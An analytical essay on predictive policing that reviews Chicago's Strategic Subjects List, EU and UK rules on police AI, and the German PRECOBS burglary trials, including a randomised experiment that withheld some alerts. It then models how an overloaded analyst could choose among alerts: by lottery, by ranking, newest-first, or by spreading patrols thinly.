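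MoRiLE, short for Management of Risk in Law Enforcement, is a scoring matrix that agencies use to set priorities among broad threats. Staff score each threat for impact and likelihood, and consider the organisation's capacity to deal with it. An agency might use it to rank burglary above vehicle theft for the coming months. A and E have the same impact and the station has the same capacity to deal with each, so only likelihood can separate them, and someone has to supply that score before the matrix can rank them.

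Kent Police's Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, described by Zilka and colleagues, came closer to what I02 needed. It estimates whether police are likely to solve a minor assault or public order offence. The user answers eight questions, and a statistical model helps decide whether to recommend investigating further, closing the case unless new evidence turns up, or asking a supervisor. The tool compares similar cases by how much further police work is likely to help. An equivalent for burglary alerts would have to estimate how likely a patrol is to prevent the next burglary, and a force could build one only with records of where its patrols had been.

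### A scored list in Chicago

Chicago police did have a risk estimate for each person on their list. In March 2013, the department introduced a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered at especially high risk of gun violence. A model built by the Illinois Institute of Technology estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted the person's arrests alongside people who were later killed, and alongside people who had themselves been arrested with a later victim, and gave more weight to recent links.

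The model gave implausibly high results for people with many links, so its developers capped the score at "500+" times the normal risk. Everyone at the cap had the same score, so analysts could not use it to rank the people at the very top.

The original plan was to list the twenty highest-scoring people in each police district and everyone at the cap. Twenty people from each of the 22 districts would have made 440, so the list of 426 can hardly have followed the plan. Saunders and colleagues explain that a central unit, the Deployment Operations Center, reviewed the scores and used its own discretion and intelligence to decide who went on the list, particularly when many people had very high scores. The center left off some people with high scores, and the researchers could use them for comparison because they resembled the people on the list in most recorded respects.

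District commanders received the names with almost no guidance on what to do. The department expected them to tailor their measures to each person and to use existing anti-gang programmes where possible. The researchers held 43 interviews across all 22 districts. In seven, officers were assigned to seek out the people on the list. In ten, officers were to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list. The other five combined the two approaches.

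Superiors also showed little interest in the list. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's regular performance meetings, where commanders answered for crime in their areas. In 69% of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. In 19%, people discussed it and the leadership gave some guidance, but the researchers found no sign that anyone followed up at later meetings.

The pilot did not reduce homicides in the city, and people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it. They were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that estimate is based on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. Officers had no clear instructions for using the list of potential victims, and Chicago police attributed the difference in arrests to officers checking it for possible suspects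 when a shooting occurred.

Scores alone would therefore probably not have solved I02's problem. He could have ranked the alerts, except for ties, but he would still have had to know what the score meant and what a patrol could do about it. The Chicago score did not distinguish people likely to be shot from people likely to shoot, which police found a problem in the field because the two call for different measures. The comparison is limited because a commander can visit a person and offer help, which is not possible with a circle on a map. The researchers also could not tell whether the approach had failed because the idea was wrong or because commanders had so little guidance.

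### Legal duties and official guidance

European law now contains rules on how people must review automated results, but they came after Egbert and Leese's interviews with operators between 2016 and 2019. In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the automated screening of airline passengers (case C-817/19), in which staff have to check each hit individually before the authorities act on it. The court held that member states must give these staff clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The rules must also ensure uniform practice and guard against discrimination.

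The judgment interprets a directive on passenger data, so it does not directly cover a burglary alert for a group of streets. It also does not bind Swiss police. Even if a German court applied the same reasoning to burglary forecasts, the result would be much like the operator checklist. Operators would have objective grounds for accepting or rejecting each alert, but no rule for choosing among twenty sound alerts when only three cars are available.

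The EU's AI Act is broader. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act prohibits some police uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which brings duties of impact assessment, transparency and human oversight. The paper adds that critics consider the Act's exceptions for law enforcement too broad. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. These duties again concern the quality of a single decision, and the Act does not require a police force to decide in advance which of several valid alerts to respond to first.

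Place-based alerts may not fall under these duties. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, profiling people and evaluating evidence. A forecast for a 500 m circle does not fit easily under any of these headings. It is also unclear whether a program like PRECOBS, which applies a fixed catalogue of triggers without machine learning, counts as an AI system under the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in policing, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest.

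British police have relied mainly on voluntary guidance. In 2025, the National Police Chiefs' Council published an AI Playbook for Policing and, with the PROBabLE Futures research project, a Responsible AI Checklist for Policing. The playbook advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to make sure evaluations capture racial disparities. Jorgensen and colleagues find that such guidelines give little help with how to evaluate a tool, and that forces rarely do so or publish the results. For someone in I02's position, evaluations would matter more than most other safeguards, because they could show which alerts are worth a patrol.

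The same researchers brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to discuss 13 police uses of AI. All three groups that returned a worksheet on forecasting crime hotspots rated it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Participants were warier of software that advises whether to continue an investigation, and three of the five groups that rated it called the risk unacceptable. Most participants came through the networks of a police programme against racial disparities, so they do not represent the public or the police as a whole. Still, their answers suggest a formal system for deciding which cases get police attention could meet more resistance than the forecasts themselves.

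Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a British force has such a system. Police do not have to follow the government's standard for publishing information about algorithmic tools, and by 2025 only two police records had appeared under it.

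## What two German trials measured when alerts were followed or withheld

The Baden-Württemberg police twice asked the Max Planck Institute for criminal law research in Freiburg to evaluate PRECOBS in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe. The researchers counted the alerts, measured the patrols that followed and, in the second trial, compared alerts that reached a station with similar ones that did not. They did not study how anyone chose among several alerts, but an analyst with twenty active alerts would need figures like these to know what they lose by ignoring one.

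Gerstner (2017) points out that the police and the software's developer planned the first trial and set aside no control areas. Every accepted alert went to a local station, so nobody could see what would have happened without it. The second trial included an experiment lasting just over five months, in which a random number determined whether each accepted alert went to a station. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, write that nobody in Germany had previously evaluated police measures with a true experiment.

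| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 October 2015 to 30 April 2016 | 1 August 2017 to 30 June 2018 |
| Forecasts accepted | 183 of 206 | 273 of 308 |
| Alerts relayed in Stuttgart | 111 | 156 |
| Alerts relayed in Karlsruhe | 72 | 39 |
| Median time from burglary to relay | 20 hours | 21 hours |
| Average staff hours per relayed alert | 48 | 69 |

Operators accepted 89% of forecasts in both trials. The figures for the second trial differ by one or two alerts between tables, which does not affect the results below.

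### How many alerts were active at once

Gerstner and Dohse put the second trial at 0.81 alerts a day. This rate covers all 273 accepted alerts, including those the experiment withheld. The stations received only 195, or 0.58 a day. Each alert usually lasted seven days, so the average numbers active at once across both headquarters were:

accepted alerts: 0.81 × 7 ≈ 5.7

relayed alerts: 0.58 × 7 ≈ 4.1

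Twenty active alerts would have required three and a half times as many new ones a day as operators accepted.

Winter was busier. Operators in Stuttgart accepted 131 alerts during the 162 days of the experiment, from 29 October 2017 to 8 April 2018. If all of them had gone to the stations, an average of 5.7 would have been active at any one time in that city alone. If alerts had arrived independently at this rate, ten or more would have been active on about one day in sixteen, and twenty almost never. Burglaries often come in series, so the real peaks were probably higher. Stuttgart had many alerts in December and again in February, and Karlsruhe had most of its alerts in November, but Gerstner and Dohse do not report the highest number active at one time.

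Burglary also fell between the winter of the first trial and that of the second, by about 20% in Stuttgart and 45% in Karlsruhe. I02, the analyst with twenty active alerts, probably worked at a busier time, covered a larger area or used settings that let more alerts through.

In Stuttgart, operators created most of the alerts. Of the 156 relayed alerts, 29 were automatic and 107 were operator alerts for burglaries in the fringe of a near-repeat area. The other 20 were free alerts, which an operator can create for a burglary outside both the area and its fringe. Operators had used free alerts only four times in the first trial. If Stuttgart had relayed only automatic alerts, the average number of active alerts would have fallen from 3.3 to 0.6.

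Operators in Stuttgart also rejected fewer forecasts (15 of 227) than those in Karlsruhe (20 of 81). If operators had rejected forecasts to keep the number of alerts manageable, those in Stuttgart should have rejected more, because they received more. Stuttgart may have had enough patrols to cover its alerts.

### What it took to respond

Police in Stuttgart spent an average of about 79 staff hours on each relayed alert, and police in Karlsruhe spent about 31. A staff hour is one officer working for one hour. A few very large operations raised both averages, and the medians were 57 hours in Stuttgart and 12 in Karlsruhe.

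At the Stuttgart average, twenty active alerts would take about 226 staff hours a day (20 × 79 ÷ 7), or 28 officers each working a full eight-hour shift on them. At the Karlsruhe average, they would take 11 officers. I02's stations, which had no time to patrol on busy days, could not have responded to twenty alerts even at the lower rate.

Combining trips would have saved little. Patrol officers recorded their work and the alert number on a form, and only seven of nearly 1,200 entries concerned more than one alert. The hours on these forms are approximate. They should equal the number of officers multiplied by the length of the operation, but matched exactly in only about 40% of entries.

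Stuttgart could put so much into each alert partly because the state's riot police helped. Gerstner and Dohse interviewed two operators and two senior detectives. The detectives first said that they could always deploy staff where needed. When pressed, they said this was harder at short notice, because the riot police have to plan their standard strength in advance. This caused no trouble in the second trial, but it had been difficult in the winter of 2015/16, when the arrival of large numbers of migrants tied up many of these officers. The detectives gave no clear answer on whether staff became free for other work when there were no alerts.

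The second trial therefore had few burglaries and plenty of extra officers, nearly the opposite of the conditions I02 described. That may be why the published interviews contain nothing about choosing among active alerts. The operators did say that they phoned the duty commander in advance to prevent problems, much like the analyst in *Criminal Futures* who called himself the guilty conscience.

Patrol officers had felt the strain more in the first trial. Gerstner's *Using Predictive Policing to Prevent Residential Burglary* reports that 62% of officers who answered an online survey in Karlsruhe wanted to keep the software, but only 41% in Stuttgart. Those who had to deal with many alerts were more often against it, and many in Stuttgart said other work suffered while alerts were active.

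The patrols produced few visible successes. In the second trial, officers made three arrests at the scene during about 190 alerts. One man ran from a check and dropped his phone and a bag containing several hundred grams of marijuana, which had no obvious connection to burglary. A low number of arrests does not show that patrols meant to deter burglars have failed.

### Clues from the first trial

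Forces could not track individual patrol cars, but the institute received anonymised GPS signals that show how much time police vehicles spend in an area. In the first trial, police presence in the operational circle was on average 73% higher during an alert than on other days, with a median increase of 49%. It rose during 94% of alerts.

In the first trial, most alerts reached a station well before 50 hours, the median time to a follow-up burglary, so patrols had a chance to prevent some of these burglaries. In the second trial, a quarter of alerts took more than 37 hours to reach a station. The first trial showed no link between how long an alert took and the number of follow-up burglaries, but almost all of its alerts went out fairly quickly, so it was a poor test of the effect of long delays.

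Gerstner also found that alerts in Karlsruhe with a larger increase in police presence tended to have fewer follow-ups. The correlation was −0.24, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. In Stuttgart, he found no such link for the GPS measure, but he found a correlation of −0.21 between follow-ups and an index of staff hours, identity checks, vehicle checks and conversations with residents.

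Both correlations are weak, and both depend on where the police chose to patrol most intensively. A station might send most of its cars to a street where it already suspects a series of burglaries, or neglect a remote district where burglars rarely return. Either choice would make follow-ups more common where patrols were more intense, even if the patrols had prevented several. Patrols may have worked better than the correlations suggest, or the correlations may reflect something else about the areas. Only a comparison in which the police do not choose the areas can settle this.

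### Withholding alerts by lottery

In the second trial, operators first decided whether to accept an alert, as usual. They then entered its number into a web application that the state criminal police had built. The application used a list of random numbers from the institute to give the alert a 50% chance of being relayed, and showed operators the result. They could not see the list, so they could not arrange for an alert they favoured to get a patrol.

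The application randomly assigned 95 of the 171 accepted alerts to be sent to the stations and 76 to be withheld. The split was uneven because the application randomized each alert separately. When an alert was withheld, the station received no instructions, but its officers could still patrol as they would after any burglary.

Gerstner and Dohse considered this ethically acceptable because nobody had shown that PRECOBS alerts prevent burglaries, and the officers might do more good elsewhere. If an unusual number of burglaries occurred in one place, operators could still send patrols there or trigger an alert regardless of the draw, as long as they documented it.

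Operators relayed alerts that the random draw had withheld five times, three of them for operator alerts. In one of these cases, in Stuttgart, they relayed the alert because of a local cluster, and officers arrested a suspect carrying burglary tools. These five decisions are the closest the trials come to a record of how operators set priorities, and they suggest that operators would prioritize an alert because of a cluster of burglaries. They also slightly weaken the experiment. If the analysis counted these alerts as relayed, that group included a few especially risky areas that chance had not assigned to it.

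### What happened after relayed and withheld alerts

The researchers counted further burglaries within 500 m and seven days of the first one. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from their published counts.

| Type of alert | Relayed, no follow-up | Withheld, no follow-up | Follow-ups per relayed alert | Follow-ups per withheld alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 18 of 22 (82%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 0.27 | 0.56 |
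| Operator | 46 of 63 (73%) | 47 of 56 (84%) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Free | 7 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| All | 71 of 95 (75%) | 60 of 76 (79%) | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Automatic alerts had fewer follow-ups when they were relayed to a station than when they were withheld, as the police had hoped. Operator alerts had more follow-ups when relayed. Neither difference is statistically significant, so chance alone could easily produce differences of this size even if relaying an alert had no effect.

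The result for automatic alerts depends on very few cases. If two of the six withheld alerts with a follow-up had had none, the comparison would have been 82% against 78%. The overall averages are even more fragile because one withheld free alert had four follow-ups. Without it, the average for withheld alerts drops to 0.35, and relayed alerts come out slightly worse.

Gerstner and Dohse suggest that operators often created alerts when burglaries were already piling up, perhaps because of offenders who are hard to deter. This could explain why patrols had no effect, but not why relayed alerts did worse than withheld ones, since operator alerts were randomly assigned to the two groups. Chance alone could explain that difference.

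When alerts were withheld and the police did only what they would have done anyway, a follow-up burglary occurred in 16 of the 76 circles, or 21%. If I02's alerts were similar, about four of his twenty would have had one. Five of the 76 withheld alerts accounted for 17 of the 30 follow-ups, although a single burglary could count towards two alerts if their circles overlapped. The benefit of choosing among alerts would therefore depend heavily on whether an analyst could recognise those few in advance.

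### The effect after adjusting for other differences

Gerstner and Dohse then used a regression to estimate how many follow-ups would occur after each alert, given whether it was relayed and several features of the area. The results depended heavily on which features they included.

| Model | Estimated change per relayed alert | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts, no adjustment | −0.16 follow-ups | 0.31 |
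| All alerts, adjusted | −0.29 follow-ups | 0.03 |
| Automatic alerts only, adjusted | −0.53 follow-ups | 0.02 |
| Operator alerts only, adjusted | −0.17 follow-ups | 0.29 |

The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this large if relaying alerts made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Even the unadjusted estimate is puzzling, because the published counts imply a difference of only 0.04. For the model, the institute left out two alerts and used its own count of follow-ups, which it says matched the software developer's count with few exceptions. Presumably a few alerts account for the gap between the estimate and the published counts.

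The effect became significant only when the researchers adjusted for the distance to the nearest junction with a motorway or federal road. Follow-up burglaries were more common near these junctions, perhaps because burglars can get away quickly, and the relayed alerts were by chance slightly closer to them. The adjustment is justified because it corrects for this small imbalance, and because the distance was fixed before the draw, so relaying an alert could not have changed it.

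The same model adjusts for the increase in police presence, which is harder to justify. Alerts are supposed to prevent burglaries through extra patrols, so comparing relayed and withheld alerts as if they had received the same increase removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure. A follow-up burglary also brings police cars into the circle, so part of the increase results from the burglaries the model is meant to explain. Every published model that includes road distance also includes police presence, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.29 would remain without the adjustment for police presence.

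Gerstner and Dohse are fairly open about these problems. They tried various models, some more robust than others, and concede that it is hard to understand why the effect appeared only after they added road distance.

They also report what the model predicts at different distances from a junction:

| Distance from junction | Follow-ups if withheld | Follow-ups if relayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
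| 500 m | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 km | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Relaying an alert cuts the expected number of burglaries by a little under 60% in both rows of the table. The model assumes that this percentage is the same everywhere, so the absolute reduction is larger near main roads, where more burglaries are expected. The table is a reason to think that follow-up burglaries are more common near junctions, but it is not evidence that burglars there are easier to deter.

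If the estimate of 0.29 is right, the police prevented roughly one burglary for every three or four alerts they relayed. At an average of 69 staff hours per alert, each prevented burglary took about 240 hours. The extra staff time would be lower because officers would have spent some of those hours in the area anyway. Gerstner and Dohse leave open whether the benefit justifies the effort, and they question whether Stuttgart's many operator alerts and large deployments were worthwhile.

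### Automatic alerts before operator alerts?

The researchers call it relatively certain that automatic alerts are more useful than operator or free alerts. If so, an overloaded analyst could simply handle automatic alerts first. The reasoning is plausible because only automatic alerts are confined to areas where near repeats were common in the past.

The experiment supports the rule less firmly than the paper suggests. A simple test of whether relaying affected the two types of alert differently, based on the published numbers of alerts with and without a follow-up, gives a p-value of about 0.09. In addition, nearly half of the automatic alerts came from Karlsruhe, where relaying an alert hardly changed how much time police spent in the area. Unless officers there used the time better, for example by coming at the recommended hours, it is hard to see how the alerts could have prevented anything.

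The stations could not have followed the rule because the PDF they received did not show the type of alert. Police presence rose by an average of 82% for relayed automatic alerts, which had better evidence behind them, and by 143% for relayed operator alerts. Most of the operator alerts were in Stuttgart, which had more officers available, so the difference may not reflect a preference.

### Patrols at withheld alerts

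Police were still present in areas where alerts were withheld. Any burglary brings some officers to the neighbourhood, and a station may send a few more on its own initiative. The experiment therefore compares policing after an alert with ordinary police work.

| Area | Relayed: average increase (median) | Withheld: average increase (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Both headquarters | 147% (92%) | 70% (14%) |
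| Stuttgart | 178% (122%) | 86% (15%) |
| Karlsruhe | 31% (8%) | 24% (8%) |

These figures compare police presence during the alert with presence in the fourteen days before the burglary. For withheld alerts, the average is much higher than the median because a few areas saw very large increases. The typical area with a withheld alert got only 14% more police time, so the two groups received clearly different treatment, at least in Stuttgart.

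An operator said that patrol officers had asked in three cases why there was no alert after a burglary, and he suspected that they had begun to judge for themselves which burglaries should trigger one. If such officers went to the area on their own initiative, the relayed and withheld groups became more alike. Overlapping circles could have had the same effect, since a car sent to a relayed alert might drive through part of a withheld alert's circle. Both would make the measured benefit of relaying alerts smaller than the benefit of patrol over no patrol. I02's neglected alerts may have been closer to getting no patrol at all, as his stations had no officers to spare.

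### Burglaries outside the circle

A patrol could also move a burglary instead of preventing it. If a burglar sees a police car and breaks into a flat 700 m away, the researchers would count this as a success. They could not test for such shifts, and they say burglars may even have moved to a neighbouring municipality.

The software developer used a broader count that covers the whole near-repeat area and its fringe, which together average more than twice the size of the circle. By this count, 37% of relayed operator alerts and 20% of withheld ones had a follow-up, and this time the difference was significant (p = 0.04). Gerstner and Dohse write that the result brings displacement to mind.

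The numbers are too small to conclude much. Taken together, the two counts give only about 11 burglaries outside the circles of the 63 relayed operator alerts and about 5 outside those of the 56 withheld ones. Most of the difference comes from burglaries inside the circles, where the patrols were. The broader count is a reason not to treat every circle without a burglary as a prevented burglary, but it does not establish that burglars moved to the surrounding area.

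### Why a random number is evidence and an analyst's pick is not

On a busy day, I02 also forwarded some alerts and withheld others. He called his choice random, but even if he had kept every memo, his records could not have shown whether patrols work.

Suppose the analyst tended to pick alerts near motorway junctions, perhaps because he knew those streets better, and that the Baden-Württemberg model's predictions were correct. The alerts he picked, 500 m from a junction, would average 0.3 follow-up burglaries, and those he left, 2 km away, would average 0.29. He would reasonably conclude that patrols make no difference, although they had cut burglaries in the areas he chose by more than half, from 0.7 to 0.3. If he had picked the remote alerts instead, he would have compared 0.12 with 0.7 and greatly overestimated the effect of patrols.

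The web application gave an alert near a junction the same chance of getting a patrol as one 2 km away, and the same was true of alerts that differed in ways nobody had recorded. The two groups could still differ by luck, as they did in their distance from main roads. But because the probabilities are known, researchers can calculate how large a difference luck could plausibly produce. That difference shrinks with more alerts, but the bias from an analyst's preferences doesn't, so even a thousand of his picks would only make a wrong estimate more precise.

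The application also left a list of the alerts that got no response, which I02's account does not contain. The institute could use this list to look up what happened in those places.

A force with too many alerts could collect this evidence without giving up any patrols, because it has to leave some areas without a response anyway. If the true rates of follow-ups were 18% for relayed alerts and 33% for withheld ones, as they were for automatic alerts in the experiment, researchers would need about 130 alerts in each group, or 260 in total, for an 80% chance of a significant result. Stuttgart and Karlsruhe together had 40 automatic alerts in one winter, so they would have needed six or seven such winters. A desk with twenty alerts active at any time would receive about 260 in three months.

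## What choosing at random costs compared with ranking

Choosing alerts at random would let a police force measure what its patrols achieve, but it would also send some patrols to places where they do little good. How many more burglaries this would allow than ranking depends on how much the benefit of a patrol varies between alerts, and on whether anyone can tell in time which alerts would benefit most.

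### Two formulas

Let *n* be the number of active alerts, *k* the station's capacity, and *b* the expected benefit of an alert, meaning the average number of burglaries that extra patrols there would prevent. Assume that every alert needs the same patrol time and that the circles do not overlap, so the benefits add up. All the alerts concern the same offence, so they don't need to be weighted by harm.

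A lottery gives each alert the same chance of a patrol, *k*/*n*. Averaged over many draws, the number of burglaries prevented is

lottery = *k* × average *b* of all *n* alerts

Someone who knew every value of *b* could serve the best alerts first and would prevent

perfect ranking = sum of the *k* largest values of *b*

When a station can serve *k* alerts, ranking prevents more burglaries than choosing at random by an average of *k* times the gap between the average for the *k* best alerts and the average for all of them. Suppose the station can serve five of twenty alerts. If patrols would prevent 0.2 burglaries at each of the twenty, both methods prevent 1.0, and ranking has no advantage. If patrols would prevent 0.8 at five of them and none at the other fifteen, the average is still 0.2, so choosing at random still prevents 1.0 on average, but ranking prevents 4.0.

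A handful of the withheld alerts in the second Baden-Württemberg trial accounted for most of the follow-up burglaries, but some of that concentration was luck. Even if all 76 alerts had carried exactly the same risk, most would have had no follow-up and a few would have had several. A ranking could not have used the part due to luck, because it can only use differences that exist before the burglaries happen.

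### Twenty alerts and a main road

The trial's regression model implies that relaying an alert prevents 0.40 burglaries if the first burglary was 500 m from a motorway or federal road junction, and 0.17 if it was 2 km away. Suppose an analyst has twenty alerts, five at the shorter distance and fifteen at the longer, and patrols can cover only five of them.

The average benefit is (5 × 0.40 + 15 × 0.17) ÷ 20, or about 0.23 burglaries prevented per alert. Serving five alerts drawn by lottery therefore prevents 1.14 burglaries on average, while serving the five near alerts prevents 2.0. A station that drew lots would have to serve almost nine alerts to match that. At the trial's average of 69 staff hours per alert, five alerts take 345 hours, so preventing one burglary takes about 300 hours with a lottery and about 170 with the ranking.

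A single draw can turn out better or worse than the average. When the lottery picks five alerts from twenty, it misses all five of the better alerts (the near ones) in 3,003 of the 15,504 possible draws, or 19% of the time. It includes exactly one of them 44% of the time, two 29% of the time, and three or more 7% of the time.

The loss also depends on how many patrols there are.

| Alerts served | Lottery | Perfect ranking | Difference |
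|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 3.41 | 3.70 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 0 |

Random choice falls furthest behind ranking when there are exactly enough patrols for the better alerts. A bad draw can waste only one patrol when only one is available, while fifteen patrols reach most of the near alerts even when assigned at random.

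### When the ranking is partly wrong

No analyst ranks alerts perfectly. In this example, five patrols sent to distant alerts prevent 0.85 burglaries, and each near alert that replaces a distant one adds 0.23. An analyst who ranks three near alerts and two distant ones at the top would prevent 1.54, which is nearly half of the possible improvement over the lottery. An analyst with only one near alert in the top five would do slightly worse than the lottery, which picks 1.25 of them on average. An analyst who had the rule backwards and always chose distant alerts would prevent 0.85.

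A ranking can also be accurate about risk and still prevent fewer burglaries than choosing at random. The model assumes that patrols prevent the same share of follow-ups everywhere. Suppose instead that burglars near motorways are professionals who mostly ignore passing police cars, and that patrols there prevent only 20% of the 0.7 burglaries expected at each alert. A patrol then prevents 0.14 burglaries at an alert near a motorway, which is fewer than at a distant one. Patrolling the five riskiest alerts then prevents 0.70 burglaries, compared with 0.81 for the lottery.

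Nobody has tested road distance as a ranking rule. In the experiment's data, Gerstner and Dohse found a rank correlation of only −0.12 between road distance and the number of follow-ups in the circle, which could be due to chance. With the software developer's broader count of follow-ups, the correlation was −0.01. Distance was clearly related to follow-ups only in regressions that adjusted for other features, so sorting real alerts by distance might help much less than the 0.86 burglaries in the example suggest.

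The loss is therefore hard to quantify for I02, the analyst who chose at random from twenty alerts. If he had no information that would have improved his choice, choosing at random caused no avoidable loss. The 0.86 is better read as the value of the information he lacked, if the model is right.

### What postponing costs

I02 also said that he postponed the alerts he did not pick, and a postponed alert loses value every day.

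A simple model gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose the risk of a follow-up burglary falls by 23% a day and only the first seven days count. Half of all follow-ups then happen within 50 hours of the first burglary, as in the first Baden-Württemberg trial. Suppose also that an alert reaches the station 20 hours after the first burglary, and that patrols always prevent the same share of the burglaries still to come.

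| Postponed by | Follow-ups still to come | Burglaries prevented at five near alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 77% | 2.00 |
| 1 day | 55% | 1.43 |
| 2 days | 38% | 0.98 |
| 3 days | 25% | 0.64 |
| 4 days | 15% | 0.38 |

Choosing five alerts at random immediately prevents 1.14 burglaries. A perfect choice of five prevents more than that only if it is made within about 39 hours, so an analyst who needs two days to identify the best of Monday's alerts would prevent more burglaries by choosing at random on Monday.

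There is only limited direct evidence on delay to support the model. Gerstner and Dohse examined how long 291 relayed alerts from the winters of both trials had taken to reach the station. In Karlsruhe, alerts relayed later had more follow-ups, but only by the broader count that extends beyond the circle. They found this hard to explain, since relayed alerts are requests for patrols inside the circle, and suggested that in the countryside a police presence may have an effect further out. The 50-hour median also has a weakness, because it comes from places that got extra patrols. If those patrols mostly prevented burglaries that would have come later, the risk without them would fall more slowly than the model assumes, and postponing would do less harm.

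### Newest first

If the risk falls with time, a rule for ranking alerts follows almost directly. The benefit of patrolling an alert today is its overall benefit multiplied by the share of its follow-ups due today:

today's benefit = *b* × share of follow-ups expected today

Sending patrols out today does not reduce the number available tomorrow, so the best plan for the week is to make the best choice each day. If the analyst does not know which alerts have a larger *b*, he can treat *b* as equal across alerts and compare them only on the second factor, which is largest for the most recent burglary. Each day, the patrols should therefore go to the *k* alerts with the newest burglaries.

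An alert's age has to count from the burglary, since the risk starts to fall then. A burglary reported a week late belongs at the bottom of the ranking, even if its alert is the newest.

An analyst who does know something about *b* can combine the two. With the road-distance estimates, a near alert is worth 0.40 ÷ 0.17, about 2.4 times as much as a distant one of the same age. At a decline of 23% a day, the near alert would stay ahead until its burglary was a little over three days older than the distant one's.

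The age of an alert could matter more than its location. Suppose an analyst's twenty alerts are spread evenly in age from 20 hours to seven days, and each alert he picks gets patrols until it expires. The newest five would have on average 60% of their follow-up burglaries still to come, compared with 28% for five chosen at random and 4% for the oldest five. On these assumptions, choosing the newest alerts prevents more than twice as many burglaries as choosing at random, and the analyst doesn't need to know which streets are more dangerous.

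Applied every day, the rule also gives every alert some patrols. If twenty alerts come in each week and the station can serve five at a time, each alert is among the newest five for a quarter of a week, or 42 hours. About 35% of all follow-ups fall in those hours. If the station instead chose incoming alerts at random and patrolled each chosen alert until it expired, it could serve about 28% of alerts, and its patrols would be present for about 22% of all follow-ups.

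Under this rule, stations would have to follow new orders every day, and a patrol that stays for less than two days may not deter a burglar who is watching the area. No police force in these studies has tried the rule, so its advantage depends on risk falling as assumed and on patrols working equally well at every stage.

### Full patrols for a few alerts or thin patrols for many

A station could also divide the same 345 staff hours equally among all twenty alerts, instead of giving some a full response and the rest none. Each alert would then get about 17 staff hours over the week instead of 69. For a car with two officers, that is about an hour and a quarter a day instead of five hours.

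If the benefit rises in proportion to the hours, a quarter of the effort prevents a quarter of the burglaries, so twenty responses at a quarter of the effort prevent the same 1.14 burglaries as five full responses chosen at random. Spreading the hours across twenty alerts prevents more only if the first hours spent on each alert do more good than the later ones.

| Share of the full effect from a quarter of the hours | Burglaries prevented at twenty alerts |
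|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 1.14 |
| 44% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.28 |

If burglars stay away after seeing one police car, the first hour of patrol each day may achieve half of the effect. Thin patrols everywhere would then prevent more burglaries than even a perfect ranking, and the analyst would not have to choose. But if burglars give up only after repeatedly encountering the police, a quarter of the patrol hours may have almost no effect.

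The German data are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. In the combined analysis of the two winters, Gerstner and Dohse compared alerts with almost no police activity and alerts with a great deal. For Stuttgart, their model predicted 0.33 fewer follow-ups at the high end, which was barely significant at the weaker of the usual levels. In Karlsruhe, a very large increase in police presence was associated with 0.27 fewer follow-ups than a very small increase, but the difference was not significant. Because both comparisons are between extremes, they reveal little about what happens at a quarter of the effort. The police also recorded the time they spent on each type of patrol to learn which types mattered, but the analysis found nothing worth reporting.

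The police chose how much to do at each alert, so these figures have the same weakness as the correlations from the first trial. A force could avoid this problem by drawing lots twice, once to decide which alerts get patrols and once to decide whether each patrol is long or short.

### The case for drawing lots

An analyst who has sorted his alerts by age may still have seven from the same night and patrols for only three. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes four ways to decide when, as here, a person's reasons do not single out one option: picking (as I02 did), randomizing (as a lottery does), deferring and judging. He argues that each can be appropriate in different circumstances.

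The most familiar argument for a lottery is that it treats people equally. As far as the analyst knows, the residents of all twenty circles have the same claim to protection, and a lottery gives each circle the same 25% chance of a patrol. Only the chances are equal, so a street can still miss out repeatedly. A street with four alerts in a winter, each with a 25% chance, would get no patrol 32% of the time. A force that wants to make this less likely could raise a street's chance after every draw it loses, as long as it records the new probabilities.

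A lottery also avoids false precision. If a list ranks one alert at 0.23 and the next at 0.22, but the estimates could easily be off by 0.2, the order is mostly noise. People may still defend that order as if it were knowledge, whereas a lottery makes it clear that nobody knew which alert was better.

Drawing lots produces the same kind of record that let the researchers estimate the effect of patrols in the second trial. A force can get such a record and still use ranking by giving higher-ranked alerts a better chance. If it gives the near alerts in the example a 60% chance each and the distant ones about 13%, an average of three near and two distant alerts get patrols, which prevents 1.54 burglaries on average, as many as the imperfect ranking did. Because some alerts of each kind get patrols and others don't, the force also learns whether road distance should be part of the rule. Researchers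 would have to weight each alert according to its chance of being patrolled, since a plain comparison would confuse the effect of patrols with the effect of living near a junction.

Choosing at random may also help by making patrols unpredictable. Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, an account of her own research in psychology, explains that in hide-and-seek the only strategy an opponent cannot exploit is to choose the place at random. A burglar who noticed that police cars always disappear two days after a break-in could undermine the rule of serving the newest alerts first by waiting for the third day. He could not do this if analysts chose alerts at random. The German trials offer no evidence on whether burglars watch patrols this closely.

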